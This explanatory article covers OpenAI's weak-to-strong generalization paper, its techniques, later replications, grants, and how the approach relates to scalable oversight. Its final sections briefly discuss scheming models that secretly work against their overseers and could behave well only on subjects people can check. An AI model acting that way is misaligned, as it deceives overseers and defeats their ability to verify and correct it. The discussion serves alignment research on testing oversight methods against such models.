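The student outperformed its supervisor in almost every combination of model sizes that Burns and colleagues tried, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the task. Without any special technique, students recovered a substantial part of the gap on language tasks, very little on chess when the supervisor was very weak, and usually about a tenth on ChatGPT preference data. For each of the three kinds of task, the researchers found a technique that improved the results, but no technique worked for all of them.

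### Plain fine-tuning on weak labels

In plain fine-tuning, which the paper calls "naive", the student trains only to match the supervisor's labels. Results were best on the 22 language tasks, where median PGR was above 20% even when the student's pretraining had used many orders of magnitude more computation than the supervisor's. PGR rose with supervisor size and with student size, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The rise with student size is more encouraging, because a larger student has a higher ceiling and must gain more accuracy to keep the same PGR.

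In their February 2024 talk, Burns and Izmailov gave an example in which a GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62% and GPT-4 trained on correct labels scored about 90%. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 50% would put the student at 76%, well above its supervisor but still wrong on almost a quarter of the questions.

For this headline case, the paper's introduction reports that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, but its results section gives a median of about 25% for the largest student and the smallest supervisor. The two passages may refer to supervisors of slightly different sizes. Both report that the confidence loss, described below, raises the figure to nearly 80%. In the talk, Izmailov put the figure without the confidence loss at roughly 30%, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what plain fine-tuning achieves across the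 widest gaps.

On the chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and students of very different sizes reached about the same accuracy. PGR was considerably higher with stronger supervisors, and could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. This was partly because the ceiling kept rising with model size while the student's accuracy levelled off. There were also hints that the largest students did worse in absolute terms. If supervising a superhuman model is more like the chess task than the language tasks, it will get harder with each new generation of models.

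Students did worst on the preference data, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was only a little smaller. The gap was also narrow, because accuracy ranged from roughly 60% for the weakest models to about 72% for the strongest ones trained on correct labels. A PGR of 10% therefore means an improvement of about one percentage point at most.

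Burns told the December workshop that reward modelling was arguably the task his team cared about most, since RLHF depends on it. The team did not know why the result was so much poorer than on language tasks and listed the question for future research. In the version of the paper published in July 2024, Burns and colleagues suggested that base models may not already represent internally which of two replies is better, though they do represent, for example, whether a review is positive.

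### The auxiliary confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student for contradicting a label even when the label is wrong and the student's own answer was right. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn what the supervisor was trying to do without learning its mistakes. They added a second term to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. For a question *x*, the full objective is

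$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, *f*(*x*) is the probability the student gives to "yes", and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) is the probability the supervisor gave. The term *f̂*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the student's own answer "hardened" to 1 if its probability is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. The weight *α* determines how much the student's own answer counts.

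The two terms can be merged into one, with a mixture of both answers as the training target:

$$L=\text{CE}\big(f(x),\;(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. The student is above the threshold, so its answer hardens to 1. With a weight of 0.75, the target is

$$0.25\times 0.3+0.75\times 1=0.825$$

Plain fine-tuning would have pulled the student from 0.8 down to 0.3, changing its answer from "yes" to "no". With the confidence loss, the target is 0.825, so the answer stays "yes" and its probability rises slightly. If the student had started at 0.55 and the threshold had been 0.5, the target would have been the same, so the method also turns weak leanings into firm answers.

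The researchers set the threshold separately for each batch of 32 questions, so that exactly half of the student's answers hardened to "yes". With a fixed threshold, a student that leaned towards "yes" on nearly every question might have become more and more certain of "yes". The rule suits these datasets because about half of their correct answers are "yes". On unbalanced data, the researchers would have had to estimate the proportion of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions, and they considered the rule practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. The rule made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases.

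The weight *α* started at zero, so the student at first learned only from the supervisor, presumably because a base model's answers are of little use until it has learned what the task is. Over the first 20% of training, *α* rose steadily to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

Once *α* reaches its maximum, the supervisor's label can no longer directly override the student's hardened answer. If that answer is "yes", the training target is at least 0.5, or at least 0.75 for the largest students, even when the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of zero. The supervisor's labels still have some effect, because they lower the student's probability of "yes" on questions where the two disagree. This can move a question out of the top half of its batch, which changes the student's hardened answer to "no".

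The confidence loss doesn't depend on which answer is correct. It strengthens the student's mistakes along with its correct answers, so it should help only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when the two disagree. The results are consistent with this. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, but it raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. The student came close to its ceiling on many datasets. Izmailov mentioned cases where the supervisor scored around 60% and the student almost 90%.

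The paper's abstract puts the resulting model close to GPT-3.5's level, while OpenAI's announcement puts it somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Burns reported that the method brought large improvements on about three quarters of the language tasks, but Izmailov counted two or three datasets where it made results worse. On those datasets, larger models often did no better than smaller ones, even when trained on correct labels, so the assumption that the bigger model knows more may not have held. The method did not help at all on the preference data.

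Other researchers' tests on openly available models gave smaller gains. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, the confidence loss raised PGR from 42.1% to 50.7% for a student with 7.7 billion parameters and a supervisor with 1.4 billion. EleutherAI tried several changes to plain fine-tuning, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. These results are compatible with OpenAI's, which showed large gains only when the gap between supervisor and student was very wide, but they suggest that a jump from 25% to 80% is unusual.

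### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Alignment researchers had long proposed aligning a slightly superhuman model first, using it to align a somewhat stronger one, and so on. This idea, known as bootstrapping, is also part of OpenAI's plan for automated alignment research. Researchers could test it using small and large language models.

On chess puzzles, students had learned fairly well from supervisors close to their own size and badly from much weaker ones. Burns and colleagues replaced one large step between supervisor and student with three smaller ones. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labelled puzzles for a third, which labelled puzzles for the final student. Each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles, so no model labelled puzzles it had trained on. The chain used more puzzles than a single step, though the final student trained on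 no more than before.

An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose the first supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if they trained on correct labels. If the first supervisor trains the largest model directly and this recovers only 5% of the gap, that model solves 23%. If each model instead trains the next one up, and each step recovers 40% of its own gap, the three larger models solve 28%, about 41% and about 56%.

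In the experiment, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising as the student grew instead of levelling off. But preliminary experiments showed only small improvements on the language tasks and none on the preference data. The researchers thought this made sense because a wider gap had not lowered PGR on those tasks, so there was less reason to avoid large steps.

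This explanation seems incomplete. In the invented example, a single large step that also recovered 40% of its gap would take the final student to only 44%, compared with 56% for the chain, where the last student has a better supervisor. If bootstrapping brings little benefit in practice, later students may be recovering less than earlier ones, perhaps because each supervisor passes on errors from the one before. On the preference data, the expected benefit would also have been so small that a preliminary experiment could miss it. In the 2024 version, Burns and colleagues asked whether repeated rounds might cause "model collapse", a gradual loss of quality in models that train on other models' output.

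### Generative fine-tuning on preference data

For the preference data, Burns and colleagues tried to make the task more familiar to the student by training it on the text of ChatGPT conversations before it saw any labels. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews develops an internal representation of whether a review is positive. The Superalignment team hoped that training on conversations would similarly help the student represent the quality of replies.

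The researchers took the conversations and candidate replies from the preference data, discarded the record of which reply people had preferred, and trained the student to predict the text, a step they call generative fine-tuning. The student then learned from the supervisor's labels as usual. Because the text included the replies that people had ranked worst, the extra step should not have revealed the correct labels. It could still have made the task easier, since people or stronger models had written some of the replies, and a student that learns to predict such text may learn something about good answers. The researchers acknowledged this possibility and suggested collecting replies only from weaker models in future.

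The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against ceiling models that had received the same extra training. PGR also improved when the supervisors received that training too. Even so, the students remained far below their ceiling. PGR reached 30% to 40%, comparable with plain fine-tuning on the other tasks, only when the researchers also stopped training when the student did best against the correct answers.

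### Overfitting to the supervisor's errors

Stopping early helped because, with further training, the student learned where the supervisor tends to go wrong and made mistakes in the same places on new questions. This is a kind of overfitting, but it differs from the ordinary kind, in which a model memorises training examples it has seen many times and does worse on new ones. The student got worse on the test questions before it had been through the training data once, so it could not have been memorising repeated examples.

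On the preference data, a student much larger than its supervisor often improved at first, then began to decline well before the end of a single pass through the data. When the two were close in size, the student usually kept improving to the end. The same pattern appeared on the language tasks.

Plain fine-tuning rewards students for imitating their supervisors exactly, so with unlimited data the performance gap recovered (PGR) would fall to zero. Students trained this way outperform their supervisors only because training stops before they have learned to imitate them fully. Collecting more weak labels could therefore make a student worse, which would be unusual in machine learning.

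At the December workshop, an audience member asked Burns whether the effect was just "a phenomenon of bad optimization", since a model that ignored the weak labels might do even better. Burns replied that GPT-4 does well on some tasks when simply prompted, but that smaller models do much worse when prompted than after training on weak labels. So the labels do help, at least for most sizes of student model.

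Burns and colleagues measured the damage from overfitting by "cheating", using the correct answers to choose when to stop training. On the preference data, this typically raised PGR by about 5 points compared with training to the end. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with the legitimate method of stopping when the student best matches the supervisor's labels. These gains may be slightly too high, because choosing the best of many noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance.

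The confidence loss removed much of the problem. When the gap between the models was large, cheating on when to stop training gained about 15 points over stopping legitimately under plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 points with the confidence loss. Training the student partly on its own answers reduces the pressure to copy the supervisor's errors, so it matters less when training stops.

### How often students copy mistakes

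The researchers also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was high on all three kinds of task and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 15% of all questions, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

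With the confidence loss, the student's answers matched its supervisor's less often, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than the supervisor's, although it had trained on the supervisor's answers and never seen the correct ones.

Larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. The pattern did not depend on stopping training early. Burns and colleagues suggested that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data. Earlier work on distillation, in which a small model usually learns from the outputs of a large one, had also found that it is hard to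 train one model to match another's predictions exactly.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, which probably explains part of the rise in performance gap recovered (PGR) with student size on the language tasks. But less agreement does not always mean more accuracy. On chess, both agreement and PGR fell as students grew. A student that rejects its supervisor's wrong answer to a yes/no question must be right, but a student that rejects a bad chess move can still play a different bad move.

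The researchers acknowledged that the trend may not continue with human supervisors. A language model's pretraining data contains a vast amount of human writing, including human errors, but little that would help it predict the mistakes of a small language model.

### What linear probes found inside the student

Burns and colleagues also examined how training on weak labels changes a model's internal activations. They used linear probes, which fit a linear function to the activations, as contrast-consistent search does, but learn from labels. If a probe predicts the answer accurately, the model represents that answer in a form that is easy to extract.

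The comparison covered a subset of the language tasks:

| Training of the model | Final answers come from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | Linear probe fitted to correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Linear probe fitted to correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | The fine-tuned model | 82% |

After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, a linear probe trained on its activations with correct labels reached 78% accuracy. This closed 60% of the gap between probing the original model and fine-tuning it on correct labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly supervised student's own answers. Training on labels that were often wrong had made the correct answers easier to find in the student's activations, even though the student did not always give them.

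The probe that reached 78% was fitted to correct labels, so it is not a usable method. But the result suggests that researchers could first fine-tune the student on weak labels, to make the right concept easy to read, and then look for that concept with a simple probe that needs no correct labels. Contrast-consistent search is the obvious candidate for the second step, though it might find what people believe rather than what is true. The result also gives some support to the idea behind elicitation, that the student has knowledge that its answers don't reveal. This support is limited because the probe may have learned part of the task from the correct labels rather than read off an answer the student had already computed.

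### Methods that did not help

Burns and colleagues also listed techniques that brought little or no improvement over plain fine-tuning. Most came from research on noisy labels or making fine-tuned models more robust.

| Method | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was surest of | Remove wrong labels | Helped when labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80% |
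| Push the student's probabilities away from 0.5 | Encourage confident answers | Helped with linear probes, but in full fine-tuning generally did less than the main confidence loss |
| Use the product of the student's and supervisor's probabilities as the target | Let the student disagree | Beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks, but did much less than the main confidence loss |
| Fit a linear layer first, then fine-tune the whole model | Preserve what the model learned in pretraining | No improvement |
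| Use stronger weight decay, dropout or low-rank updates | Limit how closely the student can fit the labels | No significant improvement |
| Have the student rephrase questions and reward it for consistent answers | Discourage arbitrary answers | No improvement on the tasks tried |
| Use a loss designed for noisy labels | Reduce the influence of wrong labels | No improvement |
| Add random errors to the labels | Make the supervisor harder to imitate | Imitation got worse, especially early on, but final accuracy did not improve |
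| Average the student's parameters over the course of training | Make the student more robust | No improvement |

These experiments were preliminary, and the researchers had not tuned each method as well as they could have. Each failure is therefore weak evidence against that method, though the failures are more informative together. Many methods for noisy labels work best when errors are scattered at random, because random errors tend to cancel out. A small model's errors cluster on particular kinds of question, so the student can learn them as a pattern. The experiments with artificial label errors also suggested that the kind of mistake matters as much as the number.

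Limiting the student's ability to fit the labels may have failed for a different reason. The agreement results showed that the largest students were already rather bad at imitating their supervisors. The researchers noted that such limits could become more useful if future models imitate well, as they expected.

Unlike the successful confidence loss, the product method does not depend on the balance of answers within a batch, so researchers might be able to adapt it to tasks in which the model writes text rather than choosing between "yes" and "no".

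### The two conclusions

Burns and colleagues mainly concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but that it is feasible to do substantially better.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues wrote that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" without additional work. In the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, they changed this to "may scale poorly". The softer wording suits the evidence better, because the experiments left out the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF and the supervisors were not people. But on every task, plain fine-tuning left a large part of the student's ability unused, and it did worst on the data that OpenAI uses for RLHF. It would be surprising if the same procedure worked well with human supervisors merely because the student was more capable.

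The second conclusion holds in the sense that a simple technique raised PGR on each kind of task. Burns and colleagues presented these techniques as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. Each technique suited a different task, and the researchers learned which one worked where by checking against correct answers. People supervising a superhuman model would have to choose without that check, and a wrong choice could leave the student worse than plain fine-tuning would. On preference data, generative fine-tuning still left most of the gap unclosed. Later work supports the claim that there was much room for improvement. On a chat dataset with small open models, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of work on existing methods, and the company's AI agents then reached 0.97.

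## The code, the grants and the first replications

On 14 December 2023, the day the paper came out, OpenAI released code for similar experiments and announced $10 million in grants. Burns and colleagues hoped to draw other researchers to the subject. Researchers who took it up had to work without OpenAI's models and some of its data, which affected what they studied and which of the original results they could check.

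### What OpenAI released

Five of the paper's authors rewrote the language experiments to run on public models, so the released code is not the code that produced the paper's results. They warned users that it was "not well tested" and used different settings. In their experience, it gave qualitatively similar results when the gap between the two models was large and researchers repeated each run with several random seeds, which vary such things as the order of the training examples.

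The main program handles only yes/no tasks. It offers plain fine-tuning and several of the paper's other training objectives, including the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. A separate folder contains the image experiment with AlexNet and the DINO networks. The release does not include the chess experiment, in which the model must write out a move.

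One command runs a series of experiments. The user lists models from small to large, and the program trains each one on correct labels. It then trains each model as a student on labels from a model of its own size and from each smaller model. For GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 Medium, this means five training runs: each model on correct labels, each model on labels from its own size, and GPT-2 Medium on labels from GPT-2. The same-size pairs are a useful control because they show how much a student gains when it is no more capable than its supervisor.

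The plotting script lists four sizes of GPT-2 and three of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest has 14 billion parameters. Anyone can download these models, and OpenAI's licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code. Beginners could run the smallest experiments on a single rented graphics card, although the code needed small repairs to work with newer versions of the software libraries.

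### What outsiders could not get

OpenAI did not release the GPT-4-family base models it had used, and at the time no other developer had released a base model as capable as GPT-4. So nobody outside the company could repeat the best-known experiment, in which a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4.

The ChatGPT preference data also stayed private. Researchers could use public comparisons instead, and the repository includes a graph of results on a preference dataset from Anthropic. But they cannot use a different dataset to determine why students recovered only about a tenth of the gap on OpenAI's data. The cause might be particular to those comparisons, or it might be generally difficult to learn preferences from a weak supervisor.

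The language tasks were easier to reproduce, since Burns and colleagues listed the sources of all 22 datasets. But the paper's graphs identify the datasets only by number, so a researcher who gets a poor result on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, cannot check whether OpenAI did too. The comparison would be useful because the confidence loss worked very well on some datasets and made results worse on others.

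### Small models and yes/no questions

Many later researchers stayed close to what the code supported. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used the code with its default settings, and *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reused most of it. *EnsemW2S* (2024), which combines several weak models into one supervisor, took most of its models from Pythia, a family that EleutherAI released in many sizes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) followed EleutherAI's replication instead and used 15 of OpenAI's language tasks.

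Other researchers also worked with small open models. The table gives their sizes in parameters.

| Study | Supervisors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | GPT-2 (124 million) and Qwen (1.8 billion) | Qwen (14 billion) |
| *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 28 models, all under 1 billion | Qwen (7 billion) |
| *EnsemW2S* | Pythia, 70 million to 1.4 billion | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion |
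| *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* | Five models of roughly 1 billion | Qwen and Llama 2 (7 billion) |
| *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* | Four models, 1 to 3 billion | Three models, 7 to 9 billion |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) |

Researchers used small models partly because they were quicker to train. In 2026, when much larger open models existed, Wen and colleagues chose a pair for which each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. They also wanted a supervisor that did better than guessing and a student that was clearly more capable. Yes/no tasks let researchers compare their results with earlier ones and calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) without grading free text.

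*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) applied the same setup to preference data. It used public comparisons of harmless and harmful replies, and had models predict which of two replies people had preferred. It divided the comparisons into three sets of 4,000, one to train the supervisor, one to train the student and one to test both. The models came from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and the largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. The task resembles OpenAI's preference task, but the models were far smaller than OpenAI's.

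Researchers can learn little about supervision from models so small that the supervisor is guessing, because its answers give the student no indication of what the task is. One of the tests in *EnsemW2S* used QuaRTz, a set of two-choice questions about how one quantity affects another. With the smallest Pythia model as supervisor and a random split of the questions, every student scored between 50% and 53%, about the same as guessing, even one with 40 times as many parameters as its supervisor. The 2025 version of *EnsemW2S* acknowledged that its method did not help when models were too small to learn anything meaningful.

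Pairs of small models were still good enough to test whether the basic effect occurs and to compare methods without using much compute. They were less suitable for testing what happens when the gap between the weak and strong models is very wide.

### The grants and the prizes

OpenAI set up the Superalignment Fast Grants programme with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the closing date. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the paper's authors, gave that date as 18 February on his website, For Our Posterity.

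OpenAI invited grant proposals on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty, resistance to adversarial attacks and methods of evaluation, among other subjects. Burns and colleagues wrote that they were especially keen to fund work related to their paper, but OpenAI did not reserve a share of the money for it. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much each funder would contribute. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

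In his workshop talk on 9 December, five days before the announcement, Burns promised more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the following year, along with $7 million in grants for alignment research more broadly. OpenAI then cancelled the prizes and moved the money into the grants programme. This probably helped researchers in one respect, since they could be paid before doing the work rather than only if it succeeded. But work on weak-to-strong generalization now had to compete with the programme's other subjects for money.

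The *Grantmaking* page of FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, lists an award to Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, to use weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman systems. The project concentrates on games such as chess and Go, where AI already plays better than any person. This avoids one weakness of OpenAI's experiments, in which the strong model was not superhuman, but board games are a much narrower setting than the ones OpenAI was worried about.

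OpenAI kept promoting the work for a few months. Burns and Izmailov presented it at an online event in February 2024. OpenAI's *Virtual Event* (2024) introduced Izmailov as a reasoning researcher who had previously been on the Superalignment team. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, two months before the International Conference on Machine Learning, which had the paper on its programme.

### An early review from outside

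In early 2024, a few participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to work on AI safety, spent a couple of weeks reading about weak-to-strong generalization to find out whether it could help produce the automated alignment researcher in OpenAI's plan. One of them, sevdeawesome, concluded in *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization* that OpenAI's empirical results were "not promising on their own" and that the paper's real value lay in turning alignment into a problem that researchers could test. But the reviewers also thought it clear that others could improve on the results.

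They noticed a limitation in the experiments that OpenAI had not emphasised. A student model can generalize from easy questions to hard ones, or from one subject to another, and most of the work they had read tested only the first. OpenAI, for example, trained and tested its students on the same kind of task. People supervising a superhuman model would also need it to learn something like truthfulness on subjects where they know the answers and then apply it where they don't.

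The reviewers also worried about pretraining leakage, the possibility that the student had already seen human-level answers to the tasks. They suggested training a supervisor from scratch on correct labels and then training a much larger student on its predictions. This would control what the supervisor had seen, but it would rule out leakage only if the student had never seen the answers either.

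### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI's interpretability team tested the basic effect on a wide range of tasks in 2024. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. OpenAI had always paired models from the same family in its language experiments. By using models from different companies, EleutherAI could check that the effect did not depend on a shared design and pretraining data. But some of the student's gain might come from better pretraining data rather than from its larger size.

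The team used OpenAI's 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more, for a total of 25. It trained a small set of extra parameters in each model, using a method called LoRA that takes little compute, and made three passes through the data. Like OpenAI, it chose when to stop training by checking the student against the supervisor's labels rather than the correct ones.

EleutherAI excluded four datasets because all three models were almost perfect on them. Three came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and the fourth was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Such high scores are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters. Something in the way the team converted the questions to yes/no form may have given the answers away.

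PGR was positive on all 21 of the others, which is good evidence that the basic effect is real and is not peculiar to OpenAI's models. EleutherAI's standard training included a version of the confidence loss, but the team also tried plain fine-tuning and found no convincing difference between the two.

### Attempts to improve the student

EleutherAI then looked for ways to recover more of the gap. It started from an analogy with Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. The supervisor's labels are better evidence for the rule "answer as the supervisor would" than for the rule "answer correctly", because they contain the supervisor's mistakes. A student may still learn the second rule if pretraining has made it much more plausible. If so, researchers might get better results by making the student rely more on its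 pretraining and less on the labels.

In the first method, the student learned from the supervisor and then relabelled its own training questions, and a fresh copy of Llama 3 learned from the new labels. If the student was more accurate than the supervisor, the copy would have better labels to learn from, and even a copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student. The team repeated this once more but found no consistent improvement. It also warned that over many repetitions the student could drift towards whatever rule comes most naturally to it, even if that rule has nothing to do with the task.

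The second method was to change the training objective. Besides the confidence loss, the team tried a softer version that uses the student's actual probabilities instead of rounding them to "yes" or "no". The team also tried leaving out questions on which the student was already confident, so that the supervisor's labels for those questions could not change the student's answers. Neither variant was convincingly better than plain fine-tuning.

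The third was to use simple probes on Llama 3's internal activations. One kind of probe gave each question the label most common among the 50 training questions with the most similar activations. The other fitted a linear function to the activations. Both learned from the supervisor's labels, so neither needed correct answers. The team used them in three ways:

- It took the probe's predictions as the final answers.
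- It dropped the tenth of the training questions on which the probe disagreed most strongly with the supervisor, and trained the student on the rest.
- It trained the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's labels.

The probes sometimes beat the ordinary student, but on many datasets they did much worse. Changing their settings, or reading activations from earlier or later in the network, did not help. OpenAI got better results with a probe on a fine-tuned student, but it had trained that probe on correct labels, while EleutherAI trained its probes only on weak labels.

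### Sixteen datasets out of 21

The confidence loss came closest to working. It beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI did not find the difference statistically significant, which usually requires a *p*-value below .05. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the method makes no difference. A *t*-test, which is based on the average improvement, gave *p* = .135. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the improvements by size and so gives less weight to extreme values, gave *p* = .079.

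The number of wins alone looks more impressive, since 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only about 1.3% of the time if each dataset were a fair coin toss. The other two tests also account for the size of each gain or loss, so the drops on the other five datasets were probably large compared with many of the gains. The confidence loss may therefore help slightly on most tasks and do more harm on a few. The 1.3% figure also assumes that the datasets are independent, but some are closely related, so EleutherAI was right to call the evidence weak.

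After so many failures, EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That is possible, since part of the remaining gap may come from what the ceiling model learned from the correct labels. But the failures could also mean that these methods were not good enough. The AI agents of Wen and colleagues later recovered far more of the gap than existing methods had, on a different task and with a student half the size of Llama 3 8B.

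### Why the size of the models matters

In OpenAI's own results, the confidence loss had brought large gains only when the gap between the two models was very wide, which may also explain its weak effect in EleutherAI's experiments. EleutherAI estimated where its own pair of models would fall on OpenAI's graph and found that the confidence loss had made little difference for OpenAI at that point either.

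The estimate rests on a simple rule. The computation needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, times the amount of text, *D*. If developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters, then

$$\text{compute}\propto N\times D\propto N^2$$

Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as Qwen1.5 0.5B, so by this rule it took about 256 times as much computation to pretrain. In OpenAI's widest pair, the factor was about ten million. EleutherAI also assumed that GPT-4 has around 2 trillion parameters. If so, the Qwen supervisor was about the size of OpenAI's smallest, but GPT-4 took more than 60,000 times as much computation to pretrain as the Llama student. Even the widest pair listed in OpenAI's code, GPT-2 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, differs by a factor of only about 13,000 under the same rule.

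These figures are rough, partly because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on an unusually large amount of text for its size. But the difference is so large that EleutherAI's result does not contradict OpenAI's. EleutherAI's result confirms that students outperform their supervisors at a scale most researchers can afford, but does not show whether the confidence loss would work as well on other very large models as it did on GPT-4.

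## How the method relates to scalable oversight

EleutherAI tried to improve the student's performance without changing the supervisor's labels, whereas scalable oversight aims to improve the labels. Within days of the release of OpenAI's paper in December 2023, researchers were discussing how weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight fit together.

### Better labels or better generalization

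Supervised learning normally relies on a labeller who knows more than the model. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) described two ways to proceed when the model knows more. Scalable oversight tries to use AI help to make the supervisor more capable than the model again, and has to keep the supervisor ahead as the model improves. Weak-to-strong generalization accepts the supervisor's flawed labels and tries to change what the model learns from them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues called the two approaches "orthogonal" because researchers can pursue either with or without the other.

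They wanted researchers to treat weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as one research direction and to compare each new technique with the best of both. This was difficult in practice because a supervisor has to follow instructions fairly well to use a debate or a critique. In 2023 only models close to the best available could do so, which left no model much stronger than the supervisor to act as the student. OpenAI's GPT-2-level supervisors left a very wide gap between supervisor and student, but they were far too weak to use such help.

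Radhakrishnan and colleagues sketched two ways to combine weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight. In one, a person asks the model to criticise two responses, then chooses between them and records how confident they are. The reward model trains either on only the confident comparisons, or on all of them with an added term that rewards confident predictions. In the other, a person splits a task into parts and hands them to copies of a language model. A stronger model then learns to imitate this whole team from labels with added noise, in the hope that it learns something more robust than how to simulate the team.

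OpenAI's preliminary tests were not encouraging for either the filtering or the noise. Filtering helped only when the labels were poor, so it may help little once AI assistance has made the labels more accurate.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed testing both approaches in the same way. If the model is not scheming (secretly working against its overseers), a sandwiching experiment can compare them directly. If it may be scheming, they proposed that one team build copies of the model that try to defeat a method, and another team show that the method still works. They thought this second test would be too harsh on some weak-to-strong methods, but they did not see how to become confident that such methods work on a scheming model. One commenter expected some oversight techniques to pass the test, but no weak-to-strong techniques. If the commenter is right, the two approaches are not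 interchangeable, even when they produce equally accurate students.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' last suggestion would reduce the need for weak supervision. People could train models on difficult subjects where they can check the work well, such as the design of cryptographic protocols, and hope that good behaviour carries over to alignment research. The researchers guessed that models would generalize more easily between subjects than from easy problems to hard ones. They acknowledged that a scheming model could tell the subjects apart and behave well only in those that people can check.

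### Leike's eight combinations

Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, thought that either approach could align superhuman models alone if it worked perfectly. He expected developers to use both, and gave eight examples:

1. With recursive reward modelling, people compare responses with AI help. Developers use the best weak-to-strong technique to train their strongest model on these comparisons, and it becomes the reward model for other systems.
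2. With debate, people judge arguments between models. Instead of training the debaters on these judgments directly, developers train their strongest model to extend the judgments to new debates.
3. With task decomposition, a model keeps splitting a task until it reaches parts it cannot split. A reward model, trained on human preferences with weak-to-strong techniques, supervises the work on those parts.
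4. Developers apply weak-to-strong techniques directly to the model that will do the work, then use that model in an oversight procedure.
5. Developers reverse this order, training a model with scalable oversight and then applying weak-to-strong techniques to it.
6. Developers use scalable oversight wherever they can and rely on generalization elsewhere, for example where checking an answer is no easier than producing it or where labels are very scarce.
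7. Developers train a model with scalable oversight and evaluate it with a reward model that learned from human labels by weak-to-strong techniques.
8. Developers train a model against a weak-to-strong reward model. People then look for problems in its behaviour, with the same model as their assistant.

Several of these depend on a strong reward model. Leike noted that his team had not yet studied how reliable such a model remains when developers heavily optimize other systems against it.

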